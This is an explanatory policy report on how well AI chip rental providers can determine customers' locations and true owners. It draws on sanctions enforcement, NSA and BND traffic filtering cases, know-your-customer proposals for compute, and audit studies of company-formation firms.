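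A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, updated in April 2026, found that 17 of 20 popular VPN services sent at least some traffic out through a different country from the one advertised. All five services that offered a location in the Bahamas were using servers in the United States. IPinfo is again promoting its own measurements here, but the timing evidence is strong, because a server that answers a computer in Miami in a fifth of a millisecond can't be in the Bahamas. A compute provider's database could therefore place a Miami server in the Bahamas when the user is in neither place.

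A provider can refuse connections from known relays, and many websites do. Some services get around this by sending traffic through ordinary people's phones and home computers. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) used one such service, BrightData, and checked the countries it claimed against a MaxMind database. They matched in all but 3 of 2,319 requests. For a provider this is worse than a relay in the wrong country, because the address is genuine and the database locates it correctly, but the user can still be anywhere.

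### Rules that require location checks anyway

Regulators have relied on this sort of evidence for years, in fields where mistakes have quite different costs.

| Regime | What the firm must do | Error tolerated | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Avoid serving people in embargoed places | None in law; in practice, some customers who hide well | The firm, through penalties, and customers it blocks by mistake |
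| EU value-added tax on digital services | Hold two consistent pieces of evidence of a consumer's country | A wrong country, if the evidence agreed | The country that loses the tax |
| Licensed US betting sites | Confirm that the bettor is inside the state | Wrong refusals, but very few wrong acceptances | Honest bettors whom the check turns away, and the site that loses their bets |

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can penalise an American firm for serving someone in Iran or Cuba even if the firm didn't know where the customer was. But its settlements have concentrated on firms that had the evidence and ignored it. BitGo, which stores digital currencies for customers, recorded their IP addresses for account security but never used them to check whether customers were in sanctioned places. It settled for $98,830 in 2020. Bittrex, a digital-currency exchange, paid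 more than $24 million in 2022 over about 116,000 apparent violations, many involving customers whose IP addresses indicated they were in places such as Iran and Crimea. Another exchange, Kraken, checked locations when people opened accounts but not when they later traded, and settled for about $362,000.

These are OFAC's own accounts, which no court tested. They still show what OFAC expects, since under its guidelines the penalty depends partly on what the firm had reason to know and how good its controls were. A firm is in a far better position if its Iranian customer used a convincing relay than if its own logs showed Iranian addresses.

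The threat of penalties also encourages firms to block too many people. In 2018 the messaging company Slack apologised after it closed the accounts of some users in North America and Europe, apparently because they had once logged in while visiting Iran or another embargoed place.

The EU's tax rule is more lenient. Since 2015, companies selling digital services to consumers have had to charge value-added tax at the rate of the consumer's country. Sellers can establish the country from two consistent pieces of evidence, such as a billing address, an IP address, bank details or the country code of a phone's SIM card. Smaller sellers need only one. Tax authorities can overturn the result if there are signs of abuse by the seller, but a seller who has followed the rule honestly does not have to be right about the country. Standard rates run from 17% in Luxembourg to 27% in Hungary, so a mistake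 on a €10 subscription sends less than €3 to the wrong treasury. For business customers, sellers rely mainly on the customer's tax registration.

Betting sites need much better accuracy, because a bet that is legal in New Jersey may be illegal a few hundred metres away. A 2006 federal law exempts bets within a single state from its ban on processing unlawful gambling payments, if the state requires location checks "reasonably designed" to keep outsiders out. An IP address is far too imprecise for this, so betting apps also use satellite positioning, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. They look for software that fakes a location or lets someone control the phone from elsewhere, and they repeat the check while the customer is playing. When New Jersey opened its online casinos in 2013, the checks wrongly turned away some players who were inside the state. Regulators accepted this because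 a wrong refusal only deprives the customer of an evening's entertainment and the site of a bet.

### What a login address is worth for rented chips

Like betting sites, a compute provider could require engineers to install location software on their laptops, but it could not do the same for the automated programs that start jobs and collect results. An engineer could also pass the location check in Singapore and then let a colleague in Shenzhen take over the session. Customers with bare-metal servers often build their own private gateway to the cluster, so the provider may see only an encrypted connection from the customer's office.

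The sanctions cases offer a better model. A large provider already has the data to look up login addresses, note which ones belong to relays, compare them with the billing country and repeat the check after sign-up. These checks cost little, so a rule can reasonably require them. A rule that required providers to be certain where their users are would punish them for relays they had no way of detecting, and they would probably respond as Slack did.

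Reasonable effort will still catch some people. An address in Shenzhen is fairly good evidence that somebody there is using the account, since few people pretend to be in China, but an address in Singapore is only weak evidence that nobody in China is using it. A provider can therefore act on the first but should not rely much on the second. The check will mostly catch careless or unaware users, which is still useful because Bittrex's logs evidently included many of both.

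The larger difficulty is that a user's location may be the wrong thing to check. Suppose everyone who logs in to the 800 H200s in Malaysia really is at the company's registered office in Singapore and uses no relay. Every address is accurate, but the parent in China still gets the trained model. If a Dutch hospital group rents the chips next to them and one of its engineers logs in from Shanghai while visiting family, the provider's system flags the hospital and passes the Singapore company.

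## How well did intelligence agencies separate domestic from foreign traffic?

Intelligence agencies have also had to work out from internet addresses who was at home and who was abroad. Their record is unusually well documented because an American court made the National Security Agency (NSA) count some of its mistakes, and a German parliamentary committee spent three years questioning the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND.

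The law made this distinction matter in both countries. To intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government normally needs a court order for each target. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lifts that requirement for foreigners abroad. A special court approves general procedures, usually once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves. They may not target Americans anywhere, or anybody inside the United States. They also may not deliberately collect a message when they know the sender and all the recipients are in the country.

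Germany's constitution protects the secrecy of telecommunications, and the BND needed a special commission's approval to collect traffic between Germany and other countries. The BND treated traffic between two foreign places as unprotected, even when it crossed German soil.

But cables carry domestic and foreign traffic together. An email from Texas can share a fibre with one from Pakistan, because internet routes depend more on cost and capacity than on borders. Both agencies therefore had to sort the traffic before they could lawfully use it.

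### How the NSA filtered the cables

In 2011 the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91% came from internet companies, which handed over the messages of accounts the NSA had named. To collect these, the NSA had to decide where each account's user was, but it did not have to sort traffic.

The other 9% came from the internet's backbone, the high-capacity cables that connect networks. The NSA calls this "upstream" collection. A 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, described the process. The telecommunications companies that run the cables must help. Equipment first filters out traffic that appears to be domestic, mainly by checking the IP addresses at each end. It then searches the rest for "selectors", identifiers such as a target's email address or phone number, and keeps only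 the matches.

Until 2017 the equipment could also collect messages between two people who weren't targets if one of them mentioned a target's email address. The NSA called these "about" communications. They made the IP filter much more important, because neither person had been through any check. PCLOB gives the example of someone in Chicago who emails a friend in Miami and mentions a target's address. The filter was supposed to discard that email.

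Intelligence agencies sometimes mistook domestic emails for international ones because a message travels in several legs, from the sender's computer to a mail server, perhaps to another server, and finally to the recipient. Equipment watching one leg sees the addresses at the two ends of that leg, which may belong to servers. If a domestic email passed through a server abroad, it looked like international traffic.

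### A reasonable belief that somebody is foreign

Before targeting someone, an analyst needed a reasonable belief that the person was a foreigner outside the United States, and could not rely only on the tip that had started the inquiry. According to PCLOB, the analyst had to check several sources and weigh everything available. The government said this was not a "51% to 49% test", so a slight balance of evidence was not enough. If one source placed the person in Karachi and another in Houston, the analyst had to resolve the conflict before going ahead. The standard was still lower than the probable cause that American police need for a search warrant.

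Analysts had to cite the documents that convinced them of the person's location, and two senior analysts reviewed each request. Automated reminders prompted analysts to look at an email account's first messages within five working days and at new ones at least every 30 days. If the user turned out to be American or in the United States, the NSA had to stop collecting and, with limited exceptions, delete what it had.

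The NSA required much less evidence about the purpose of targeting someone than about that person's location, which even an agency with its resources found easier to document. Its policy required only a note, typically no longer than a sentence, on why the target would produce useful intelligence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board observed that outside reviewers therefore examined this judgement less rigorously than the one about location.

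In 2013 the Justice Department reviewed a year of the NSA's targeting decisions and found that 0.4% had picked an account whose user was in the United States or was American. This is a good result for such difficult work, but it is a minimum, because the review could count only the mistakes that the NSA later noticed.

### The sample of 50,440

The cable filter was harder to assess, and for three years the court that supervised it did not know what kind of data it collected. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, by Judge John Bates, the government first told the court in May 2011 that upstream equipment collected "transactions" rather than individual messages. A transaction is whatever set of data a device on the internet handles as one unit. It can hold a single email or many messages, as when someone opens a webmail inbox and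 the server sends a page of them at once.

If one message in a bundle contained a selector, the NSA collected the whole bundle. The equipment generally couldn't tell a bundle from a single message, let alone extract only the message with the selector. PCLOB explains that internet companies change their formats so often that even a perfect filter would soon be out of date.

At the court's prompting, the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. About 90% of the sampled transactions were single messages, and the other 5,081 were bundles of messages. Ten of the bundles contained at least one message whose sender and recipients were all in the United States.

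Ten in 50,440 scales to about 2,600 in 13.25 million. Because the sample had so few hits, the NSA estimated a range of 996 to 4,965 such bundles in the six months, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

The estimate for single messages was much weaker because reviewers had set them aside without checking whether they were domestic. When Bates asked, the NSA gave no number and said only that domestic messages should be no more common among them than among the bundles. Bates therefore applied the bundles' rate, 10 in 5,081 or 0.197%, to nearly 12 million single messages, and estimated that about 23,000 were domestic in six months.

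| | Bundled transactions | Single messages |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 5,081 | About 45,000 |
| Wholly domestic cases found | 10 | No count given to the court |
| Estimate for a year | 2,000–10,000 | Up to 46,000 |
| Basis | Hand review | Assumes a rate no higher than for bundles |

The well-known finding that the NSA collected "tens of thousands" of wholly domestic communications a year comes mostly from the last column. Bates treated that number as likely, but the calculation gives an upper limit, and the true figure could have been well below it.

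The true figure for bundles could also have been higher than the sample suggests. Reviewers could not decide whether 224 of the 5,081 bundles contained a domestic message, even after reading every message in them. That was more than twenty times the number they identified as containing one. Bates accepted that few of the 224 were likely to contain a domestic message but would not assume that none did.

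In just over half of the sampled bundles (2,668), the person using the account was abroad but was not a target. Scaled up, that came to at least 1.3 million bundles a year. Bates pointed out that if only 1% of them included one message involving an American, the NSA would be collecting over 10,000 such messages a year in addition to the domestic ones.

Before the review, the government had told the court that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic communication in its upstream collection. This was apparently true because nobody had looked for one systematically. Bates also noted that it was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

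### What the court found unlawful

Bates was plainly unhappy with the filter but did not rule that the filter itself broke the law. The government argued that it had collected the domestic messages unintentionally, through a failure of its equipment. He rejected this because the equipment was working as designed, and someone who knows that a result is practically certain generally intends it. By October 2011 the NSA knew that it was collecting thousands of domestic messages.

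But the statute forbids collecting a message that the agency *knows, at the time,* to be domestic. The NSA knew that the stream contained such messages, but its equipment could not identify them as they passed. Because of this, Bates concluded that the targeting rules complied with the statute, though he wrote that the agency had "circumvented the spirit" of the law.

The unlawful part was how the NSA handled the bundles after collecting them. Section 702 requires "minimisation" procedures, which limit how much information about Americans the agencies collect, keep and pass on. The NSA proposed to keep bundles for at least five years. Analysts who opened one would not have to deal with any message they did not want to use, unless it was obviously domestic, and nobody would mark the bundle to warn the next analyst. Bates found that this tended to maximise the keeping of irrelevant private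 messages, and that it violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The government pointed out that these messages were a tiny share of the total, but Bates replied that the absolute number was still very large. He gave the government 30 days to fix the procedures or stop collecting the bundles at issue.

It fixed them. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* from 2012, the new procedures took effect on 31 October 2011, and the court approved them on 30 November. The NSA would do the following:

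- keep the transactions most likely to contain domestic or other protected messages in a separate store, which only specially trained analysts could open;
- move a transaction to the general databases only after one of those analysts had found no domestic message in it, and mark it permanently as having come from the separate store;
- destroy any transaction once somebody recognised a domestic message in it;
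- not use messages to or from Americans that had no link to a target, except to protect against an immediate threat to life;
- delete upstream data after two years instead of five.

None of this improved the filter. The NSA kept collecting the same bundles, and the court was satisfied because the agency now handled its mistakes properly.

The NSA also had to deal with the older data, since using the results of unauthorised surveillance can be a crime. In April 2012 it told the court that it had decided to purge all the upstream data it could identify from before 31 October 2011. It could not identify all of it, because some had gone into stores where it could no longer be distinguished from other data. The court decided that the criminal provision did not cover data that nobody could reasonably recognise as upstream data, because the provision applies only to people who know or have reason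 to know that the data came from unauthorised surveillance.

### The argument moves from cables to databases

The compromise lasted about five years. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had been searching upstream data for Americans' identifiers, which the rules forbade, much more often than it had previously disclosed. Judge Rosemary Collyer called this a very serious Fourth Amendment issue and criticised the agency's lack of candour. In April 2017 the NSA stopped "about" collection and said it would delete most of its older upstream data. Congress banned "about" collection in 2024.

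This protected Americans' privacy more than any improvement to the filter, because each message now had to be to or from someone who had been through the targeting process. It also shows the weakness in the 2011 settlement, since the court had accepted poor sorting in exchange for strict handling, which then failed too.

In 2014 PCLOB found the core of the programme lawful but warned that "about" collection and searches for Americans brought it close to the constitutional limit. It also asked the NSA to review its filters periodically. In a second report in 2023, the board's Democratic majority wanted court approval for searches that use Americans' identifiers, but its two Republican members disagreed. In January 2025 the White House removed the three Democrats, leaving the board with too few members to issue reports.

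Which companies must help with surveillance became an important question for data centres in 2024. A company had refused to comply with an order under Section 702, arguing that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" as the law defined the term. The surveillance court agreed with the company in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The type of company was redacted from the public rulings, but The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned a cloud computing data centre.

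Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It made exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Critics said the wording could cover landlords, cleaners and repair firms. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of company in the dispute, but a later administration could drop that promise.

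Read literally, the new wording covers a colocation landlord who can't see into a tenant's servers. The duty is to help an agency reach the communications of targets the agency has already chosen, and it doesn't require the landlord to find out who the tenants are or what their chips are doing.

The 2024 law also set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, and Congress failed to agree on a replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress first extended the deadline by ten days, to 30 April, and that some telecommunications carriers might stop taking part if the law lapsed. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes a second extension, of 45 days, after Republican defections defeated versions lasting 18 months and five years. The main dispute was whether officials should need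 a court's permission to search the collected data for an American's messages.

The House had voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years without that requirement, but had attached the renewal to a ban on a government digital currency, and in June the Senate declined to take up the bill. Another attempt at a temporary extension then failed "in bipartisan fashion" (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and Section 702 lapsed for the first time.

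Collection has continued anyway. Existing court orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a November 2026 newsletter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but worried that companies would start refusing to comply. Senator Mark Warner thought Congress could renew the law in 2026 only by attaching it to a larger bill, and Senator Dick Durbin doubted that Congress could do so at all.

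### The BND's filter at Frankfurt

Frankfurt has one of the world's largest internet exchanges, DE-CIX, where hundreds of networks exchange traffic. This makes the city a good place to collect communications between foreign countries, but it is hard to avoid collecting Germans' communications too. From 2004 to 2008, the BND and the NSA tapped Deutsche Telekom lines there in a joint operation called Eikonal. The BND later collected traffic at DE-CIX itself.

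The BND used a multi-stage filter called DAFIS to remove Germans' communications. The first stage looked for formal signs of a German connection, such as phone numbers beginning with +49 and email addresses ending in .de. For internet traffic, the filter also used IP addresses. The second stage compared what was left with a list of foreign-looking numbers and addresses that the BND knew belonged to Germans. A further stage looked for signs of German interests, such as the names of certain companies. Staff who later found a German's message while checking by hand were supposed to remove it.

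Edward Snowden's disclosures led the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry in 2014, which spent much of its time on this filter. The filter's error rate was hard to establish. A success rate of about 95% in Eikonal's early tests was widely cited, and BND witnesses described later improvements and manual checks that followed the automatic ones. Nobody published a measurement like the NSA's sample.

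Three experts connected with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, advised the committee in 2016 that IP addresses and similar signs could not reliably separate Germans' internet traffic from everyone else's. This is plausible, since the first stage would miss a German who writes in English from a Gmail account while travelling in Spain, and the second would catch the message only if the BND already knew the address. Even a filter that caught 99% of German connections would let a million through if 100 million passed in a day.

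DE-CIX sued the government and lost in 2018. The Federal Administrative Court held that the exchange could not rely on its customers' right to secrecy when the state ordered it to hand over traffic. The exchange had to supply the data, and the BND was responsible for sorting it.

Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the 2016 law that formally authorised the BND's foreign collection. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of telecommunications binds German authorities even when they monitor foreigners abroad. Parliament had assumed the opposite, so the law was unconstitutional. The judges still allowed the collection, with weaker protection for foreigners abroad than for people in Germany, which meant that the BND still had to tell the two groups apart.

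The court required the BND to use the technical means available to filter out the communications of Germans and people in Germany, and to keep improving them as technology advanced, but it did not require a perfect filter. When someone noticed that a protected message had got through, the BND had to delete it at once, except in narrow emergencies. The judges also wanted limits on the volume and purposes of collection, special protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent supervisors who could make binding decisions.

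The new law took effect in January 2022. It bans the collection of Germans' personal data from this traffic and requires automatic filters and the deletion of any such data they miss. It also created the Independent Control Council, whose judicial members review surveillance orders before they take effect. The Constitutional Court has continued to require sorting. In an October 2024 decision on the BND's monitoring of traffic between Germany and abroad for cyber threats, it objected, among other things, to the lack of an adequate rule for removing purely domestic communications.

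### How far the comparison holds for rented chips

A compute provider has a much easier task in one respect, because it can question its customers. The NSA collected about 26.5 million transactions a year from people it had never dealt with and couldn't ask where they were. A provider may have only a few dozen customers who rent chips by the hundred. It has contracts with them, can demand documents, and can delay the rental until the answers make sense. Checking these customers is closer to the NSA's work on individual targets than to the cable filter, and the Justice Department's review suggests that careful work on individual cases can keep known errors well below 1%.

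Compute providers face some of the same difficulties, however. A reseller's account resembles a bundled transaction, since one label covers many people and the provider sees only the label. A login check can get a user's location wrong when the connection passes through a company gateway in Singapore, just as the cable filter did when a message passed through a foreign mail server. Traffic also doesn't show the legal category of the person or company behind it. Messages have no field identifying the sender as a US citizen, and nothing in the traffic to the 800 H200s in Malaysia shows that the customer's ultimate parent is in China.

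The published error rates of 0.197% and 0.4% are also poor guides to how many disguised customers a compute provider would miss. They measure how often the agencies wrongly kept the messages of Americans or Germans, which was the courts' concern, and few of those people were trying to look foreign. A chip regulator is concerned with the reverse case, a restricted customer who deliberately looks like a permitted one. The equivalent for the agencies would be a foreign target who routed messages through American servers so that the filter discarded them as domestic. Neither agency has published an estimate of how often that happened.

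The NSA's sampling method is still worth copying. A provider could choose customers at random and investigate their ownership far more thoroughly than it normally would. If it examined 200 and found no hidden foreign parent, it could be about 95% confident that the true share among its customers was below 1.5%, provided that the investigators would have recognised such a parent. That condition may be hard to meet, since the NSA's reviewers could not classify 224 bundles. A provider could examine all of its largest customers instead of sampling them.

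Bates's ruling is also relevant to rules for compute providers. If a rule forbids only rentals that the provider *knows* to be for a restricted company, a provider can comply by learning very little about its customers. It may be certain that some of its resellers' customers have Chinese parent companies without knowing which ones. The NSA was in that position with domestic messages, and a separate duty to look for mistakes and correct them improved its behaviour.

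The courts in both countries tolerated imperfect sorting because the agencies had to limit the damage afterwards by separating doubtful data, deleting what they should not have, and answering to outside supervisors. A compute provider can keep records, repeat its checks and submit to audits, but deleting data does little to limit the harm from its mistakes. Once the NSA destroys an American's email, most of the harm is over. If a provider discovers two months into a rental that the customer's parent company is in China, it can end the contract, but the customer may already have downloaded the trained model.

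## Can a provider tell who its customer really is?

Banks have had to investigate their customers for decades, and proposals for vetting the people who rent AI chips mostly copy the banks' procedures, known as know-your-customer checks or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out what the checks might look like for computing. For the Singapore company that wants 800 H200s in Malaysia, they would go roughly like this:

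1. The company supplies its name, registration number, registered address and list of directors, and the provider compares these with Singapore's company register.
2. The directors and senior managers identify themselves, with dates of birth, nationalities and official identity numbers.
3. The provider looks at who is paying. At, say, $2.50 per chip-hour, 800 chips cost about $1.4 million a month, and a new company with no sales must be getting that money from someone. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer who won't explain its funding could lose access.
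4. The company names its beneficial owners, the actual people who own or control it. American rules usually count anyone who has at least 25% of the ownership or exercises substantial control.
5. The provider traces the companies above the customer until it reaches the ultimate parent, and finds out where that parent has its headquarters.
6. The company says what it wants the chips for, and whether anybody else will use them.
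7. The provider repeats the checks when the customer orders many more chips, changes hands, or uses the chips in a way that doesn't fit what it said.

Independent records back up only some of a customer's answers. A public register confirms that the company exists, and a bank has presumably done its own checks on whoever holds the account. But the ownership chart usually comes from the customer, and the provider may have nothing to compare it with. For the purpose of the workload, the provider has only the customer's statement, which Egan and Heim concede is difficult to verify.

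A list of beneficial owners may also omit the ultimate parent. A large listed company can have thousands of shareholders but none who owns 25%, so the form might name only a chief executive. The parent's place of registration can be misleading too. Alibaba's listed parent is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for customers using about as much computation as it took to train the best models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Other customers could rent as before. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so they expected the scheme to affect a handful of models and a few big providers.

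Providers could apply the threshold using their billing records, and could often tell in advance from a customer's contract that the customer would exceed it. For other cases, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access.

The 800 H200s show how high this threshold was. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and those chips would need about 290 days at full speed to perform that many. The warnings would come after about 145 and 230 days, so a customer with a six-month contract would get one warning and never face the full checks. The same rental exceeds the threshold in the November 2026 rule on its first day, because that rule measures how powerful the chips are, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme measures how much work they have done.

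This was partly deliberate. Egan and Heim were worried about the most capable models, and they acknowledged that the scheme would miss smaller, specialised ones that might help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. They also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, arguing that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but nobody can recall an exported one. They would have required a licence for large rentals only when the customer was on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

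Customers could try to stay under any threshold by dividing a project among several accounts or providers. Banks have had the same problem since American law began requiring them to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, because some customers make smaller ones to avoid being reported. Providers could compare records to find customers they share, although Egan and Heim noted that American competition law might restrict this. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

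Their best argument that the scheme is feasible is that few customers need so much computing. By one estimate, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they have to check many millions of people, whereas officials could investigate a few dozen chip customers individually. The history of banking also suggests that the rules have to be enforced. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports from banks rose sharply.

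### The 2024 American proposal

The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much broader scheme in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. It combined two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The second, Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110), added provisions on foreign resellers and the training of large models.

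The rule would have covered American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), whatever the size of the customer, and even free trials. Each provider would have had to:

- collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account;
- check the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were;
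- keep the records for two years after the account closed or anyone last used it;
- deal only with foreign resellers that ran similar checks, and drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it did not;
- report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, including training through a reseller;
- certify each year that its procedures were up to date, and say how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

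Providers would not have had to verify American customers unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold capacity to a foreigner. But they would first have had to work out which customers were American, and BIS asked the public whether the information on its list was enough to do so. It had already decided not to require national identity numbers because it thought that would be unduly burdensome.

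The proposal also left a large gap abroad. It did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. A Malaysian data centre renting out its own 800 chips would have been outside the rule unless it was reselling an American company's service.

BIS left the exact technical conditions for the AI reports to be set later. Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whether or not anyone intended to use it for hacking.

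BIS had received 21 comments on the identity checks in 2021, before the AI provisions existed. Most commenters who discussed existing practice said providers normally required an email address and a payment method but otherwise collected no standard set of information. Many supported verification in general but expected substantial costs and wanted freedom to concentrate on risky customers. Some thought malicious users were skilled enough to get around the checks, and others feared that foreign customers would move to non-American providers. Commenters also asked BIS not to force companies to break European or Californian data-protection law. BIS replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exemption, and that it would let each provider design its own procedures.

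Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the new duties concerning foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order survived, so BIS could still have finalised the basic identity checks, but it apparently never did. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), part of an automatic index of federal rules, lists no final version of the proposal. The index may have missed one, but American officials also took a different route in November 2026, when they began expecting chip suppliers to keep records of foreign data centres' customer checks (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

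### What can hide the real user

A provider can carry out all these checks and still not learn who is using its chips, often without anyone having lied to it.

When a provider can't tell who its customer really is, the most common reason is that the customer bought through a reseller, because the provider's records stop at the reseller's account. BIS complained in its 2024 proposal that foreign resellers might not track identity at all, in which case no one can get the names with a court order.

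Subsidiaries raise a different problem, because their documents can be genuine. An honest company will name its Chinese parent when the provider asks who owns it, so asking is most of what the provider needs to do for these customers.

A provider has little to investigate about a newly formed company, which has no old accounts, past customers or press coverage. Government blacklists don't help, since they list only organisations that officials already know about. After Washington added seven companies to the Entity List in November 2026, Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to serve them, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. A data centre could comply by checking customers against those seven names, but that check would miss a company registered the following week.

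The hardest customer to recognise is an intermediary that trains a model for someone else. Suppose the Singapore company belonged entirely to two Singaporean engineers instead of a Chinese parent. If a Chinese firm hired the company to train a model, every answer about ownership would be correct, but the finished model would still go to China. Only the contract between the two companies would show this. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore tells companies to ask who ultimately benefits as well as who signs. The provider can ask this in writing and make a false answer a breach of contract, but it has no register to check the answer against.

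### Thousands of emails to company-formation firms

Nobody has published a test of how well compute providers identify their customers, but there is a very good test of a closely related business, the firms that set up companies for other people. International standards require companies to be traceable to their real owners, and in practice this depends on these firms asking for identity documents.

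In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company formation firms ask their customers for identification. They emailed firms around the world as 21 fictional consultants who wanted to set up a company while keeping their affairs confidential. The emails asked about the price and which identity documents the firm needed. *Global Shell Games* reports 7,466 approaches to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) give 7,456 approaches, and the outcomes in a 2022 follow-up add up to 7,146, but the main results are the same with all three totals.

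Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents. The more widely quoted figure of 48% also includes firms that asked for some identification but not a certified copy of an official photo document, which was the researchers' standard for full compliance.

American firms did especially badly. Only ten of the 1,722 in a separate sample (0.6%) met the full standard. Among those that replied, 41.5% asked for nothing, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

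The researchers randomly varied the emails to test whether firms reacted to signs of risk. Consultants who came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement were about as likely to get an offer that required no documents as seemingly low-risk consultants from Scandinavia and Australia (8.9% of emails against 8.7%). Emails suggesting a link to terrorist financing got such offers less often, at 5.4%, mostly because more firms ignored them. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference.

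When the consultant offered extra money for confidentiality, the share of firms insisting on certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. The paper calls this a precipitous fall, which seems too strong because the share asking for no documents also fell. The drop is still a bad sign for chip rental, where one customer can be worth over a million dollars a month.

A decade later, the researchers tried again. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the two rounds:

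| Result, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted some identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Many governments had tightened their laws in between. Findley and colleagues are cautious about saying that things got worse, because the two groups of firms were different, but the table shows no sign of improvement. They also found that the strength of each jurisdiction's rules in 2010 accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how firms behaved. In related research on banks, also with fictitious customers, the same team again found little sensitivity to risk, as ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports.

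These experiments are only a rough guide to chip rental. A formation firm may earn a few hundred dollars from a customer and never hear from it again, while a provider negotiates a large contract over weeks and can visit the customer's office. The experiments also measured only whether firms asked for documents, so they can't show how often a firm that asked would have spotted a forgery. But they show that a company renting chips may be untraceable because nobody recorded its owner when it was set up.

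Ownership registers were supposed to fix this. When Findley and colleagues wrote, the British register required no proof, and it listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Since November 2025 Britain has required directors and controlling owners to verify their identity, with a transition year for existing ones. This should remove fictitious people from the register, but it doesn't prove that a verified person owns the company.

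Other changes have made ownership harder to look up. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in November 2022. Egan and Heim had hoped that a new American reporting requirement, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Only public agencies can consult Singapore's central register of companies' controllers, so the Malaysian data centre has to ask its Singapore customer who owns it.

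### Chinese customers, and what their providers knew

Several Chinese organisations rented advanced American chips between 2024 and 2026, and the known cases involve surprisingly little deception.

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had paid a Chinese intermediary 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Reuters found the purchase in a public tender document, but didn't establish whether Amazon knew who was behind the intermediary's account. Amazon said it complied with American law.

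In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported a much larger deal. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use. Indosat knew that INF Tech was the customer. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal as long as the work did not help Chinese military intelligence or contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

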